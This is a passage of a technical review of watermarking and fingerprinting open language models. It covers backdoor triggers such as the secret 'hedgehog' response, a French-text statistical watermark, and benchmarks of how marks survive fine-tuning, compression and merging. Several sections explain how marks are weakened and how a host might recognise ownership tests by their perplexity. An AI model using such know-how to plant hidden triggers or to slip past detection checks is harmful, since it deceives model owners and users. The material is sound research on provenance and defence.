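The loss in utility from their largest test, with 24,576 triggers in the same model, is harder to state because Nasery and colleagues published the scores only as a graph. They write in the abstract that the model's utility did not degrade, but in the graph's caption they describe "a low loss in utility". When the triggers were natural questions with random responses, they saw a significant drop after only 256 triggers. In a separate experiment, the scores of Gemma 9B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fell by about 5% in relative terms, which would be 3 points for a model that had scored 60. The researchers also call this loss low.

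Another version widens some of the model's layers and trains only the added weights, so every original weight keeps its value. With 0.1% extra weights, the marked model scored better than one marked in the usual way. The added weights still contribute to the model's answers and can change them, so even this version needs testing.

A backdoor watermark changes the model's output distribution almost by definition, because a model that has learned to answer "hedgehog" to a secret prompt has a different distribution for that prompt. *EditMF* (Wu et al.) argues that backdoor methods "inevitably distort the model's original sampling distribution" and so make the model perform worse. Worse performance doesn't follow from that change, and test results don't support it as a general rule. Ten triggers left average scores level or slightly higher, although a level average is weaker evidence of harmlessness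 than it appears. With 1,024 triggers, the result depended heavily on which responses the owner chose and how carefully they trained the model.

### What "no significant loss" can mean

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those that could have been on the test, the score has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), which is 1.4 percentage points. If the owner then tests the marked model on another 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or 2.05 points. The scores of two equally good models can therefore easily differ by up to 4 points, so a watermark that lowered accuracy by 3 points could appear harmless.

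The owner can compare the two models much better by giving them the same questions and checking their answers one by one. In this invented example, the unmarked model scores 70% and the marked model 68%.

| | Marked model right | Marked model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked model right | 670 | 30 |
| Unmarked model wrong | 10 | 290 |

The two models did equally well on 960 questions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the other 40, which split 30 to 10. If the watermark had made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 attempts. The standard error of the paired difference is about 0.63 points, less than a third of the earlier figure, so the 2-point loss is clear here, although it would be hard to distinguish from noise between two separate samples.

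Pairing helps most when the models rarely disagree, as two versions of the same model should. To measure a one-point loss with a standard error of half a point, the owner would need about 17,000 questions per model with separate samples, or 1,600 with pairing if the models disagree on 4% of questions.

Researchers normally run both models on the same benchmark, so they have the data for a paired comparison. But the tables in *Instructional Fingerprinting* and in the paper by Gloaguen and colleagues give only total scores, which don't show how many answers changed. Readers therefore have to use the wider margin when interpreting individual results.

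With the French watermark, Llama 3.2 1B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 37% to 31%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the drop to the fragility of small models under any fine-tuning, but it may not be real. The drop is about ten of HumanEval's 164 problems, and scores on separate samples of 164 problems could differ by 10 percentage points by chance.

A version of the watermark that marks mathematical text instead of French lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, from 61% to 56%. Gloaguen and colleagues report no significant drop on any benchmark for this model, and its average over all eight stayed at 58%. But the 5-point drop on GSM8K is larger than chance would usually produce, even between separate samples, where the margin is about 3.8 points. GSM8K is also the benchmark that tests the marked subject most directly, so a loss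 would be expected there.

A loss can be statistically insignificant because the test was too small to detect it, or practically insignificant because it is too small to matter. An owner who wants to show that a watermark is harmless should decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, say one point, and test whether the data rule out anything worse. In the paired example, the plausible range for the loss is about 0.8 to 3.2 points, so that watermark would fail this test.

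Even a paired test compares only two particular models. If the owner repeated the embedding with different triggers, the result would differ slightly, so Nasery and colleagues ran their main experiments three times.

### What happens to French

Benchmarks can also fail to show a loss because they measure the wrong thing. On FrenchBench, a set of tests in French, the French watermark lowered the three models' scores by 1 to 3 points. Gloaguen and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini grade the models' written answers from 0 to 10.

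| Model | French, before | French, after | General questions, before | General questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.10 | 3.18 | 5.78 | 5.52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.47 | 5.12 | 6.62 | 6.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.90 | 4.82 | 6.86 | 6.64 |

The grades for French fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points, a much larger loss than FrenchBench suggests. A model can pick the right answer to a test question and still write bad French. In one sample answer, the marked Llama 3.2 1B recommends "un little tube PVC" for repairing a tap. In another, the marked Qwen model writes "cette termes" instead of "ce terme".

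The watermark's strength, δ, probably explains much of this. In the main experiments, δ is 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. If green tokens would normally get a quarter of the probability, the marked model learns to give them about 95%. The best word is often red, so the model has to use another. A lower δ reduces the damage, but the owner has to ask more questions to detect the watermark. FrenchBench accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B was 61% at the weakest setting and 57% at the strongest, compared with 59% for the unmarked model. Even the weakest setting was detectable within 1,000 questions, so an owner who cares about French-speaking users could choose a much weaker watermark than the one in the main experiments.

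The loss may also affect customers who adapt the model. Fine-tuning on French conversations raised the unmarked Qwen model's FrenchBench score from 59% to 63%, but raised the marked model's only from 57% to 59%. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the watermark does not hinder fine-tuning, since the marked model improved, but the gap between the two models grew from 2 points to 4. On Galician, which the watermark was not meant to affect, both models improved by about the same amount.

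### Leakage into other subjects

A statistical watermark could also spread beyond the subject it was meant for. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a model's mathematical text, then asked the model 1,000 questions each on programming, health and general topics. They detected the watermark only in the mathematics. They report leaving out the part of the training loss that protects other subjects, which makes the result more convincing.

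This test checks only for a surplus of green words, so it would not reveal other changes. In the table above, the French watermark slightly lowered all three models' grades on general questions, by 0.10 to 0.26 points. The researchers consider these differences negligible.

Other experiments in the same paper did find some leakage. When the model was instructed in a system prompt to answer French questions in English, its answers still contained a weaker version of the signal. The researchers also trained a model to watermark only the text between an opening and closing marker. This model continued to favour green words slightly after the closing marker, but only when the text between the markers was watermarked, apparently because it was imitating what it had just read. In a model with four separate watermarks, each tied to its own marker and key, the detector for one key sometimes responded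 to text generated with another.

### Secret responses to the wrong prompts

A different concern with exact triggers is that the model may give its secret response to someone who never typed the trigger. *Instructional Fingerprinting* tested this on twelve models that the researchers had marked and then fine-tuned on ordinary data, as a customer might. Ordinary instructions never produced the secret response, "hedgehog". The researchers also tried inputs that resembled the triggers but contained a new jumble of characters from the same sources. Eight models never gave the secret response to these inputs, and two gave it 0.9% of the time. The two Llama 2 models fine-tuned on a dataset called Dolly gave it 19.6% and 35.7% of the time.

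These two models had evidently learned something broader than ten exact strings. The risk to users is small because few people mix classical Chinese with Pokémon names. Four marked models also wrote 2,000 sentences each without a prompt. The Japanese word for hedgehog appeared in one of the 8,000 sentences, which explained what the word meant.

False activation can still occur in a model that shows a rate of 0% in a limited test. If 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no secret response, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 unexpected answers a day for a service with a million daily queries. There is good reason to expect a far lower rate when the triggers are random strings, but less reason when real users might type them, as with natural questions or the contradictions in *CTCC*. Schemes with triggers of the second kind therefore need much larger tests.

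When a user does type a natural trigger, the effect depends on the response the model was trained to give. Nasery and colleagues list one trigger that begins "Proteins are the building blocks of life", which the marked model continues with a sensible remark about enzymes. Under the older method of pairing questions with unrelated responses, the model follows a similar sentence with a comment on the architecture of Le Corbusier. Perinucleus sampling avoids such unrelated responses, but the unlikely responses it selects may still be false.

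In an example from Gloaguen and colleagues' own version of the scheme, the trigger is a question about who gave the United Nations the land for its New York headquarters. The marked model learned to reply that no country had given New York City to the United Nations, and that the headquarters were at first on the west side of Central Park. In fact, John D. Rockefeller Jr. paid for the site, which is beside the East River. An unmarked model might get this wrong too, but here the owner trained the model to repeat the mistake. A benchmark would not reveal the error unless it included that question. The invented novels in *EditMF* are safer in this respect because questions about them have no true answer for the watermark to replace.

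### Are backdoors harmful in themselves?

Shao and colleagues argue in *Explanation as a Watermark* that benchmark scores cannot show whether a backdoor watermark is harmless. They accept that these watermarks barely affect performance on ordinary inputs, but object that the owner has deliberately installed a way to make the model give a wrong answer on demand, which an attacker who discovered it could also use. They therefore define a harmless watermark as one that leaves the model performing about as well as before on both trigger and ordinary inputs. Any scheme that relies on wrong answers fails this definition, regardless of how many triggers it has.

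One watermarking method puts the mark in the reasons for the model's answer and leaves the answer itself correct, so a picture of a frog is still labelled "frog". Each part of a trigger picture counts as a plus if it pushes the model towards its answer and a minus if it pushes the model away. During training, the owner arranges for these pluses and minuses to spell out a chosen message. To read the message, the owner covers different parts of the picture at random, sends each version to the model, and uses the changes in output to estimate each part's sign. This method also changes the weights, so the owner still has to measure its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour.

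The usual reply is that the triggers are secret and rare. If only the owner knows the ten strings and nobody types them by accident, no user receives the wrong answer. This reply is strongest when the triggers are fixed strings and the response is innocuous. An attacker who learned the triggers in *Instructional Fingerprinting* would gain little from making the model say "hedgehog".

It is weaker for the classifiers that Shao and colleagues mainly have in mind. Many watermarking schemes for these classifiers use a pattern as the trigger, such as the word "TEST" stamped on a picture, and the model learns to mislabel any picture that carries it. Someone who learned the pattern could choose which pictures the model gets wrong. The 100 fixed images that Adi and colleagues used do not give an attacker the same freedom.

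Using the triggers to prove a case also tends to make them public, and every copy already released will keep responding to them. The choice of response therefore matters more than the secrecy of the trigger, and an owner should choose a response that would do no harm if everyone knew how to trigger it.

A statistical watermark on a whole language or subject affects ordinary users, because its trigger is neither secret nor rare. If the owner watermarks French, for example, every French-speaking user gets the altered answers. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make the model worse for some users and say that the owner should choose the subject carefully. They also show that the owner can confine the watermark to text that follows a special token, which ordinary users would never type. That would protect French speakers, but a host could easily spot the token.

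## Do the marks survive fine-tuning, compression, merging and ordinary deployment?

Hosts rarely run a model as the owner released it. They may fine-tune it for their own customers, compress it to save memory or merge it with another model, and they usually add a system prompt and choose their own sampling settings. Any of these changes may weaken the owner's mark, even if the host isn't trying to hide where the model came from.

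### How a change weakens a mark

Targeted fingerprints and exact backdoor triggers both depend on the model giving a particular answer with high probability, so fine-tuning can damage them in the same way. Suppose the recorded answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 98%. The full answer then appears 92% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers each probability to 80%, the full answer appears only 41% of the time, while a one-token answer would still appear 80% of the time. A watermark's owner can prepare for this by training the model to give the answer with higher probability, while a fingerprint's owner can only search for a better prompt.

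Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser scale, and pruning sets the least important ones to zero. Either can erase a watermark that consists of many small changes. If the watermark raises a weight from 1.000 to 1.013 and the host stores weights to the nearest 0.05, the weight is rounded back to 1.00.

Merging usually averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. If a host averages a marked model equally with the unmarked original, it halves every change that the watermark training made to the weights. Averaging the marked model instead with one that someone else has fine-tuned heavily also dilutes the peculiarities that a post-release fingerprint depends on.

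Deployment doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't affect tests that read them, but it can change the model's answers. If a system prompt makes the model begin with the company's name, the output will fail an exact-match test even if the recorded answer follows. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the host's software looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the owner's chosen tokens become a small part of a much longer prompt.

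Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If one token is four times as likely as its only rival at a temperature of 1, a temperature of *T* changes those odds to 4^(1/*T*). At 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, so the likelier token appears 94% of the time, compared with 80% at 1 and 72% at 1.5. For a four-token answer with the same odds at every step, the chance of an exact match at those temperatures would be 78%, 41% and 26%.

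### Fingerprints on 149 model instances

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, covers 13 kinds of change, from fine-tuning to role-playing prompts. It compares each of 13 source models from seven families with all 149 model instances, for a total of 1,937 pairs. TRAP had an AUC of 0.712 and identified 22.7% of the derivatives at a false positive rate of 1%.

Two methods that read the weights did far better. HuRef had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 94.3% of the derivatives at the same false positive rate. The method from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which compares the standard deviations of weight matrices, had an AUC of 0.995 and caught 99.2%. Two other methods did worse, though they also had white-box access. REEF, which compares the models' internal states, had an AUC of 0.896, and a method that compares gradients had an AUC of 0.798.

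Only 65 of the benchmark's 149 instances have different weights. The other 84 are the seven families' instruction-tuned models (versions trained to follow instructions) running with various system prompts, sampling settings or retrieved documents. Their weights are exact copies, which makes the benchmark easier for weight-based methods than its size would imply. The results for each kind of change are therefore more informative than the overall score. The table gives AUCs for HuRef, TRAP and Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares ordinary answers statistically.

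| Change | HuRef | MET | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| Further fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.505 | 0.619 |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on | 1.000 | 0.509 | 0.661 |
| Quantisation | 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.743 |
| Merging | 0.985 | 0.568 | 0.670 |
| Distillation | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.567 |
| Role-playing system prompt | Weights unchanged | 0.719 | 0.762 |
| Different sampling settings | Weights unchanged | 0.728 | 0.757 |
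| Retrieved documents | Weights unchanged | 0.699 | 0.697 |

HuRef still worked almost perfectly after fine-tuning and merging. Fine-tuning lowered MET's performance to chance and TRAP's most of the way to chance. TRAP's score on the instruction-tuned models as released barely changed with role-playing prompts or different sampling settings, and fell by 0.06 with retrieved documents.

HuRef can score perfectly on distillation in LeaFBench because the distilled models there inherit the source model's weights. In general, a student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. DeepSeek made one of the benchmark's models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B on answers from its own larger model. LeaFBench treats Qwen as the source, so it tests whether Qwen's weights are still recognisable, not whether DeepSeek could recognise a student trained on its model's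 answers.

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method classifies correctly, is misleading here. A suspect model can descend from at most two of the 13 sources, the base model of its family and the instruction-tuned version, so a test that never reported a match would be right at least 84.6% of the time, compared with 82% for TRAP.

### Perfect rankings, narrow margins

Wu and colleagues report much better results for Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting (TCF), which tests the suspect model with multiple-choice questions and counts how often it picks the target letter. They tested TCF on four source models and 9 to 16 derivatives of each, made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adaptation to a language or profession, pruning or merging. TCF had an average AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when the wording of a prompt changes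 slightly. ProFLingo averaged 0.888 and TRAP 0.793.

TCF ranked every derivative above every independent model for three of the four sources, which gives an AUC of 1. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and some of the gaps between scores were as small as possible. The next table converts the published scores of individual models into counts of target letters out of 20 questions.

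| Source model | AUC | Source model itself | Lowest derivative | Highest independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 1.000 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.944 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 1.000 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

In two of the three perfect results, the weakest derivative scored just one answer higher than the strongest independent model. If a model gives the target letter 40% of the time, its score will typically vary by about two answers between sets of 20 questions, so a new set could easily change the order of some of these models.

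The source models Llama 3 and Mistral also scored below the recommended minimum of 80% to 95%. Llama 3 gave the target letter for only 13 of its 20 prompts, and Mistral for 12 of its 20. A derivative is unlikely to do better than its parent, so derivatives of these two models could lose few target letters before they scored like independent models. TCF's clearest miss was a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for Italian, which gave six target letters, while four independent models gave seven each.

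TCF's AUC on the base version of Qwen3 stayed above 0.91 at every sampling temperature the researchers tried, and was lowest at high temperatures. The researchers also queried the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models. Llama gave the target letter for 29% of the prompts, while three independent models gave it for 0%, 6% and 12%. This confirms that the prompts can work through a real API, but the test didn't cover derivatives because OpenRouter had no comparable set of them.

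When the researchers merged the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B in various proportions, TCF's AUC stayed at 1, while TRAP's fell to chance. But these models are closely related and probably share many of the peculiarities that the fingerprint uses. Merging with a more distantly related model would be a harder test.

Wu and colleagues also tested distillation in its usual sense by training a Llama 2 model on Mistral 7B's answers to 2,472 multiple-choice questions. On Mistral's TCF fingerprint, the Llama 2 model outranked 31% of the independent models before this training and 88% afterwards. TRAP and ProFLingo did not detect the training. The TCF result is interesting because the student contained none of Mistral's weights. But the student had learned from the same style of question that the fingerprint uses, so it may have been unusually easy to recognise. A student trained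 on conversations or code might not show the same effect.

### Reasoning models and temperature

Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF) should depend less on sampling, because it compares the probabilities that different models assign to the suspect's text instead of checking for a particular answer. Yang and colleagues tested it on three reasoning models and three standard chat models. They left TRAP out of the reasoning tests because its search did not converge on suffixes that reliably produced the chosen number. They do not explore why, but a possible reason is that TRAP relies on controlling the first words of the reply, and a reasoning model normally starts with a long chain of intermediate steps.

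| Source model | TOPF: AUC | TOPF: derivatives caught | TRAP: AUC | TRAP: derivatives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.946 | 93% | Search failed | Search failed |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.961 | 89% | Search failed | Search failed |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.987 | 90% | Search failed | Search failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.822 | 54% | 0.875 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 100% | 0.779 | 51% |
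| Mistral 7B | 0.985 | 87% | 0.875 | 69% |

The shares of derivatives caught were measured at a false positive rate of 3%, three times the rate used for the LeaFBench figures. TOPF did better than TRAP on Qwen2.5 and Mistral but worse on Llama 3.1, where TOPF missed nearly half of the derivatives. Yang and colleagues suggest that TRAP benefits from the chat models' steadier output.

The comparison with perplexity shows why the owner needs the reference models. On the DeepSeek model, a simple perplexity score had a higher AUC than TOPF, 0.965 against 0.946. But at a false positive rate of 3%, it detected 72% of the derivatives, while TOPF detected 93%. Perplexity ranked most pairs correctly but gave a few independent models high scores, and an owner has to set the threshold above those scores to avoid accusing those models.

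The main tests used a temperature of 0.6. On the three chat models, raising the temperature made the earlier black-box methods less accurate but left TOPF's accuracy about the same.

The number of queries matters more. On Qwen3 8B, TOPF's AUC was 0.889 with three queries and 0.961 with 20.

Yang and colleagues also measured how each change affects the signal. For every response from a derivative of the DeepSeek model, they averaged the probabilities that the source model gave to the tokens, then subtracted the highest such average from any reference model. A positive difference means that the source model gave the tokens a higher average probability than any reference model did.

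| Suspect model | Difference in average probability |
|---|---|
| The source model itself | 0.126 |
| Quantised | 0.108 |
| With retrieved documents | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.063 |
| Merged | −0.033 |
| Independent | −0.045 |

Fine-tuning removed half of the signal and merging removed all of it. On this model, TOPF had an AUC of 1 for system prompts, retrieved documents, fine-tuning and quantisation, but only 0.114 for merging. Most of the unrelated models looked more like the parent than the merged model did. The test included only one merged model, so it shows that merging can defeat the method, but not how often. MET, which did poorly on most of the other changes to the weights, scored 0.957 on the merged model.

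### Why TRAP has three different scores

TRAP scored 0.71 in LeaFBench, an average of 0.79 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and between 0.78 and 0.88 in those by Yang and colleagues. The method was essentially the same in all three, so most of the difference must come from the models and test conditions. The type of source model explains much of it.

| Test | Source models | TRAP's average AUC |
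|---|---|---|
| LeaFBench | 6 base models | 0.59 |
| LeaFBench | 7 instruction-tuned models | 0.84 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 base models | 0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 instruction-tuned model | 0.93 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 instruction-tuned models | 0.84 |

Yang and colleagues tested TRAP only on instruction-tuned sources, and their average is the same as LeaFBench's average for such models. LeaFBench also includes the three families they used. TRAP scored higher in LeaFBench than in their tests on Qwen2.5 7B (0.84 against 0.78), lower on Llama 3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.88) and the same on Mistral 7B (0.88). The apparent disagreement between the two papers therefore comes almost entirely from LeaFBench's base models.

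Shao and colleagues think base models are harder to fingerprint because their answers are more random and varied. The make-up of the benchmark probably contributes too, because all 84 deployment variants run an instruction-tuned model. If that model is the owner's source, 12 of its derivatives in the benchmark have exactly its weights, whereas if the source is the base model, those 12 have all been through instruction tuning. Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP to recognise an exact copy, so it should do well when the source is the instruction-tuned model and badly when it is the base model.

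Wu and colleagues tested no deployment variants, so every derivative had altered weights. TRAP can still get a high AUC on such models from a very faint signal. Five of the nine derivatives of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model gave the chosen number in only 1% to 3% of attempts. None of the independent models with published scores gave it at all, so even 1% was enough to rank a derivative above all of them.

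With Mistral as the source, 15 of the 16 derivatives never gave the chosen number. They tied with the independent models, and TRAP's AUC was 0.60. With Llama 3 as the source, an unrelated model, Vicuna-13B, gave the chosen numbers 56% of the time, more often than seven of the 13 derivatives did. The suffixes may have pointed to the answer through their meaning, a risk Gubri and colleagues had found when they designed the method.

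LeaFBench's shorter TRAP search, 100 rounds instead of 1,500, may also have mattered. It was long enough to make the source model answer correctly, but a longer search might make the model give that answer more firmly, which may help it survive more fine-tuning. Nobody has published a comparison of the two search lengths on the same models.

Even the weight-based methods scored lower in Yang and colleagues' tests. HuRef's AUC was 0.994 in LeaFBench but ranged from 0.903 to 0.960 across their six sources. AUC depends on the models tested as well as the method, so a difference of 0.05 between two papers is weak evidence of which method is better.

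### How many triggers survive fine-tuning

Researchers usually test a backdoor watermark by fine-tuning the marked model on ordinary data and counting the triggers that still work. Nasery and colleagues call the share of triggers that survive "persistence". They fine-tuned their marked versions of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, and counted a trigger as surviving if the secret response was still the model's most likely next token.

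With 1,024 natural-English triggers, persistence depended on the response and on the two safeguards that protect the model's normal behaviour.

| Response | Surviving triggers, without safeguards | Surviving triggers, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 39.8% | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus token | 97.1% | 77% |

Perinucleus responses lasted far better than random ones and did less damage to the model's general performance. With Perinucleus responses, the safeguards raised the average benchmark score by about 3 points but lowered persistence by 20 points. Keeping the weights close to their original values protects the model's performance, but it also leaves the secret responses only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so a small change can make an alternative more likely again.

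Adding more triggers has a similar effect. When Nasery and colleagues embedded 8,192 triggers, just over 60% survived. That is a smaller share than with 1,024 triggers, but it leaves about 4,900 working triggers instead of 790, so an owner who plans to use up triggers in repeated tests would prefer the larger set. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, close to half of the 8,192 survived.

The source of the response also matters. Responses taken from smaller Llama models did no extra harm to the marked model but made the triggers less durable. The model had assigned those responses a lower probability before training, so training had to change it more.

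When paired with random responses, triggers made of random tokens were also more durable than triggers in natural English. Nasery and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning data contains nothing like the random strings, and Tsai and colleagues give the same explanation for the strange prompts in RoFL.

### Three watermarks under the same changes

The most useful comparison of backdoor watermarks is by Gloaguen and colleagues, who tested Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting and their own French watermark under the same model changes. They used instruction-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the fingerprint success rate, the share of five independent detection attempts in which the owner's test is positive. The figures below are averages over the three models and, where a row covers several settings, over those settings too.

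| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Three short system prompts | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 0.73 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on three datasets | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

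All three watermarks survived changes in temperature and mild compression. After fine-tuning, the French watermark still passed every attempt, while the other two nearly always failed. Instructional Fingerprinting averaged 0.40 after fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.10 on the two smaller ones. The version of Instructional Fingerprinting tested was the one that works through queries, not the more durable one with a private adapter.

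The fine-tuning was modest. For the mathematics problems, the researchers trained for 600 steps, using 38,400 examples in batches of 64. They tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and neither consistently did less damage to the marks.

System prompts could also defeat the exact triggers without any change to the weights. With a prompt telling the model to advertise the service's name before answering, Instructional Fingerprinting failed all five attempts on the smallest model and passed all five on the largest. With the prompt "Talk like a pirate", it failed on all three models. Scalable Fingerprinting was erratic. On the largest model, it usually passed with the pirate prompt but failed with one that only told the model to acknowledge the user's question.

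### Reading a score of zero

The zeros for Scalable Fingerprinting seem to contradict Nasery and colleagues, who found that 77% of 1,024 triggers survived fine-tuning on Alpaca in a model of the same family and size. Part of the explanation is the rule for saying yes. Instructional Fingerprinting passes if just one of its eight triggers produces the secret response. If each trigger worked a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the owner would still succeed in 90% of attempts. For Scalable Fingerprinting, Gloaguen and colleagues required

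*m* ≥ 1,024/3 + √((1,024/2) × ln(1/α)),

where *m* is the number of matching responses and α is the accepted false positive rate, here one in 1,000. The first term is 341, the number of matches to expect from an unmarked model that guesses correctly a third of the time. The second is a safety margin of 59. The owner therefore needs 401 matches, and a model in which 400 triggers still work scores zero.

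The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because 77% of 1,024 is 788, well above 401. The two teams also counted matches differently. Nasery and colleagues checked a single token, while Gloaguen and colleagues trained the model to give longer replies, some of them several sentences, and required the entire reply to match. If a reply has 50 tokens and the model samples each correct token with 99% probability, the whole reply matches 61% of the time. At 98%, it matches 36% of the time, which is below the threshold. Gloaguen and colleagues also used chat models instead of a base model and a different recipe for the training data.

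Their version of the test is therefore stricter than it needs to be. The one-third figure is a worst case for a single token chosen from three candidates, whereas an unmarked model would very rarely reproduce several sentences exactly. A lower threshold could have detected some of the copies that scored zero. It is unclear how many, since the success rate doesn't show how many triggers survived.

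A success rate of 1.00 is still uncertain when it comes from only five attempts. A test that worked 55% of the time would pass all five about 5% of the time. The evidence for the French watermark is stronger than five passes alone, because it passed in every setting on all three models. It also used 1,000 queries per attempt, compared with eight for Instructional Fingerprinting.

### Why the French watermark lasts

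Fine-tuning also weakens the French watermark, but 1,000 answers together usually contain enough of the signal to detect it. This was true of all three models, even after fine-tuning on real French conversations, which directly overwrites the behaviour that carries the mark.

Gloaguen and colleagues cite *Mark Your LLM* (2025) among the earlier papers that found statistical watermarks in open models unready for use, because the watermarks harmed text quality and faded even under ordinary fine-tuning. Those watermarks covered everything the model wrote, so Gloaguen and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5 3B that watermarked all its text with one that watermarked only French. They fine-tuned both on data outside the French domain, tested both with French questions, and found that the full watermark had faded much more than the French-only one.

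This surprised the researchers, since both models received the same fine-tuning and test. A plausible explanation is that the fully watermarked model had learned to mark text in general, so fine-tuning on unmarked text in any language taught it to stop in every language. The other model had already learned to write unmarked English alongside marked French, so more unmarked English would have had little effect on its French.

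### Why an AUC and a success rate cannot be ranked

Comparing TCF's AUC of 0.986 with the French watermark's success rate of 1.00, or with Instructional Fingerprinting's 0.17 after fine-tuning, doesn't show which method is more durable, because the numbers measure different things. An AUC compares derivatives with independent models and uses no threshold. A fingerprint success rate applies a fixed threshold to repeated tests of one model and doesn't use independent models. Persistence counts triggers, without a threshold or independent models.

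Suppose a host fine-tunes a model that contains 1,024 triggers, and 400 of them still work, while no unrelated model matches more than 50. This copy has a persistence of 39%, an AUC of 1 because it outscores every unrelated model, and a success rate of 0 if the threshold is 401 triggers. A test that classified every model as a derivative would have a success rate of 100% but an AUC of 0.5.

TCF's results include a similar case. Its AUC on the base version of Qwen3 was 1, but four derivatives gave the target letter for only eight of the 20 questions. An owner who had set the threshold at half the questions would have missed all four.

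False alarms must be checked separately from the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each watermark's test on the three unmarked models and got no false detections. For the French watermark, they set the threshold at a theoretical false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. An AUC requires testing a large pool of other developers' models, which neither check does.

A direct comparison would have to test both kinds of mark on the same derivatives. LeaFBench and the TCF and TOPF tests compare post-release fingerprints only with one another, and Gloaguen and colleagues compare only marks that the owner trains in. A practical obstacle is that researchers can fingerprint the thousands of fine-tuned models that volunteers have put on Hugging Face, but those models descend from originals without the researchers' watermark, so a watermark test on them is bound to fail. A fair comparison would require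 researchers to watermark a model, search for a fingerprint of the marked model, and then make all the derivatives themselves. They would also have to set both tests to the same false positive rate and allow the same number of queries.

Tsai and colleagues compared RoFL, which leaves the model unchanged, with methods that train a mark into the weights, and report that RoFL identified altered models more reliably. This is good evidence that a mark can last without being trained into the model. It does not settle which kind lasts longer in general, because RoFL prepares for fine-tuning by searching for prompts that work on several derivatives at once, and an owner could prepare a trained watermark in the same way.

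## Can the host tell that it is being tested?

If the host recognises a test, it can treat the owner differently from its paying users, and the owner may then fail to find the mark, however well it has survived. The host might recognise a test from an odd query, such as TRAP's strings of gibberish, or an odd answer, such as "hedgehog" in reply to a request to decrypt a message. Even if each query and answer looks normal, many answers together may show a pattern, such as the French watermark's bias towards certain words.

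An owner who already has the suspect model's weights avoids this problem, because comparing weights involves no queries to the service.

### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure how odd a query looks by its perplexity. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

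(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the text were gibberish and each token had a probability of one in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

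*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scored the queries of several methods with two language models, Llama 3 and the older, smaller GPT-2. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) made similar measurements for models that answer questions about images. The table gives average perplexities.

| Queries | *KinGuard*, scored by Llama 3 | *KinGuard*, scored by GPT-2 | *SIF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 11,249 | 5,296 | 1,261 |
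| Instructional Fingerprinting | 1,048 | 245 | 2,467 |
| Chain & Hash | 86 | 168 | Not tested |
| KinGuard | 15 | 33 | Not tested |
| SIF | Not tested | Not tested | 45 |
| Ordinary queries | Not tested | Not tested | 76 |

Perplexity scores depend heavily on the model used to compute them. GPT-2 assigned much lower perplexity than Llama 3 to the Instructional Fingerprinting queries, but higher perplexity to the Chain & Hash queries. A query's score therefore means little without the scores of ordinary queries under the same model. Those also vary widely, from 10 to 805 in *SIF*.

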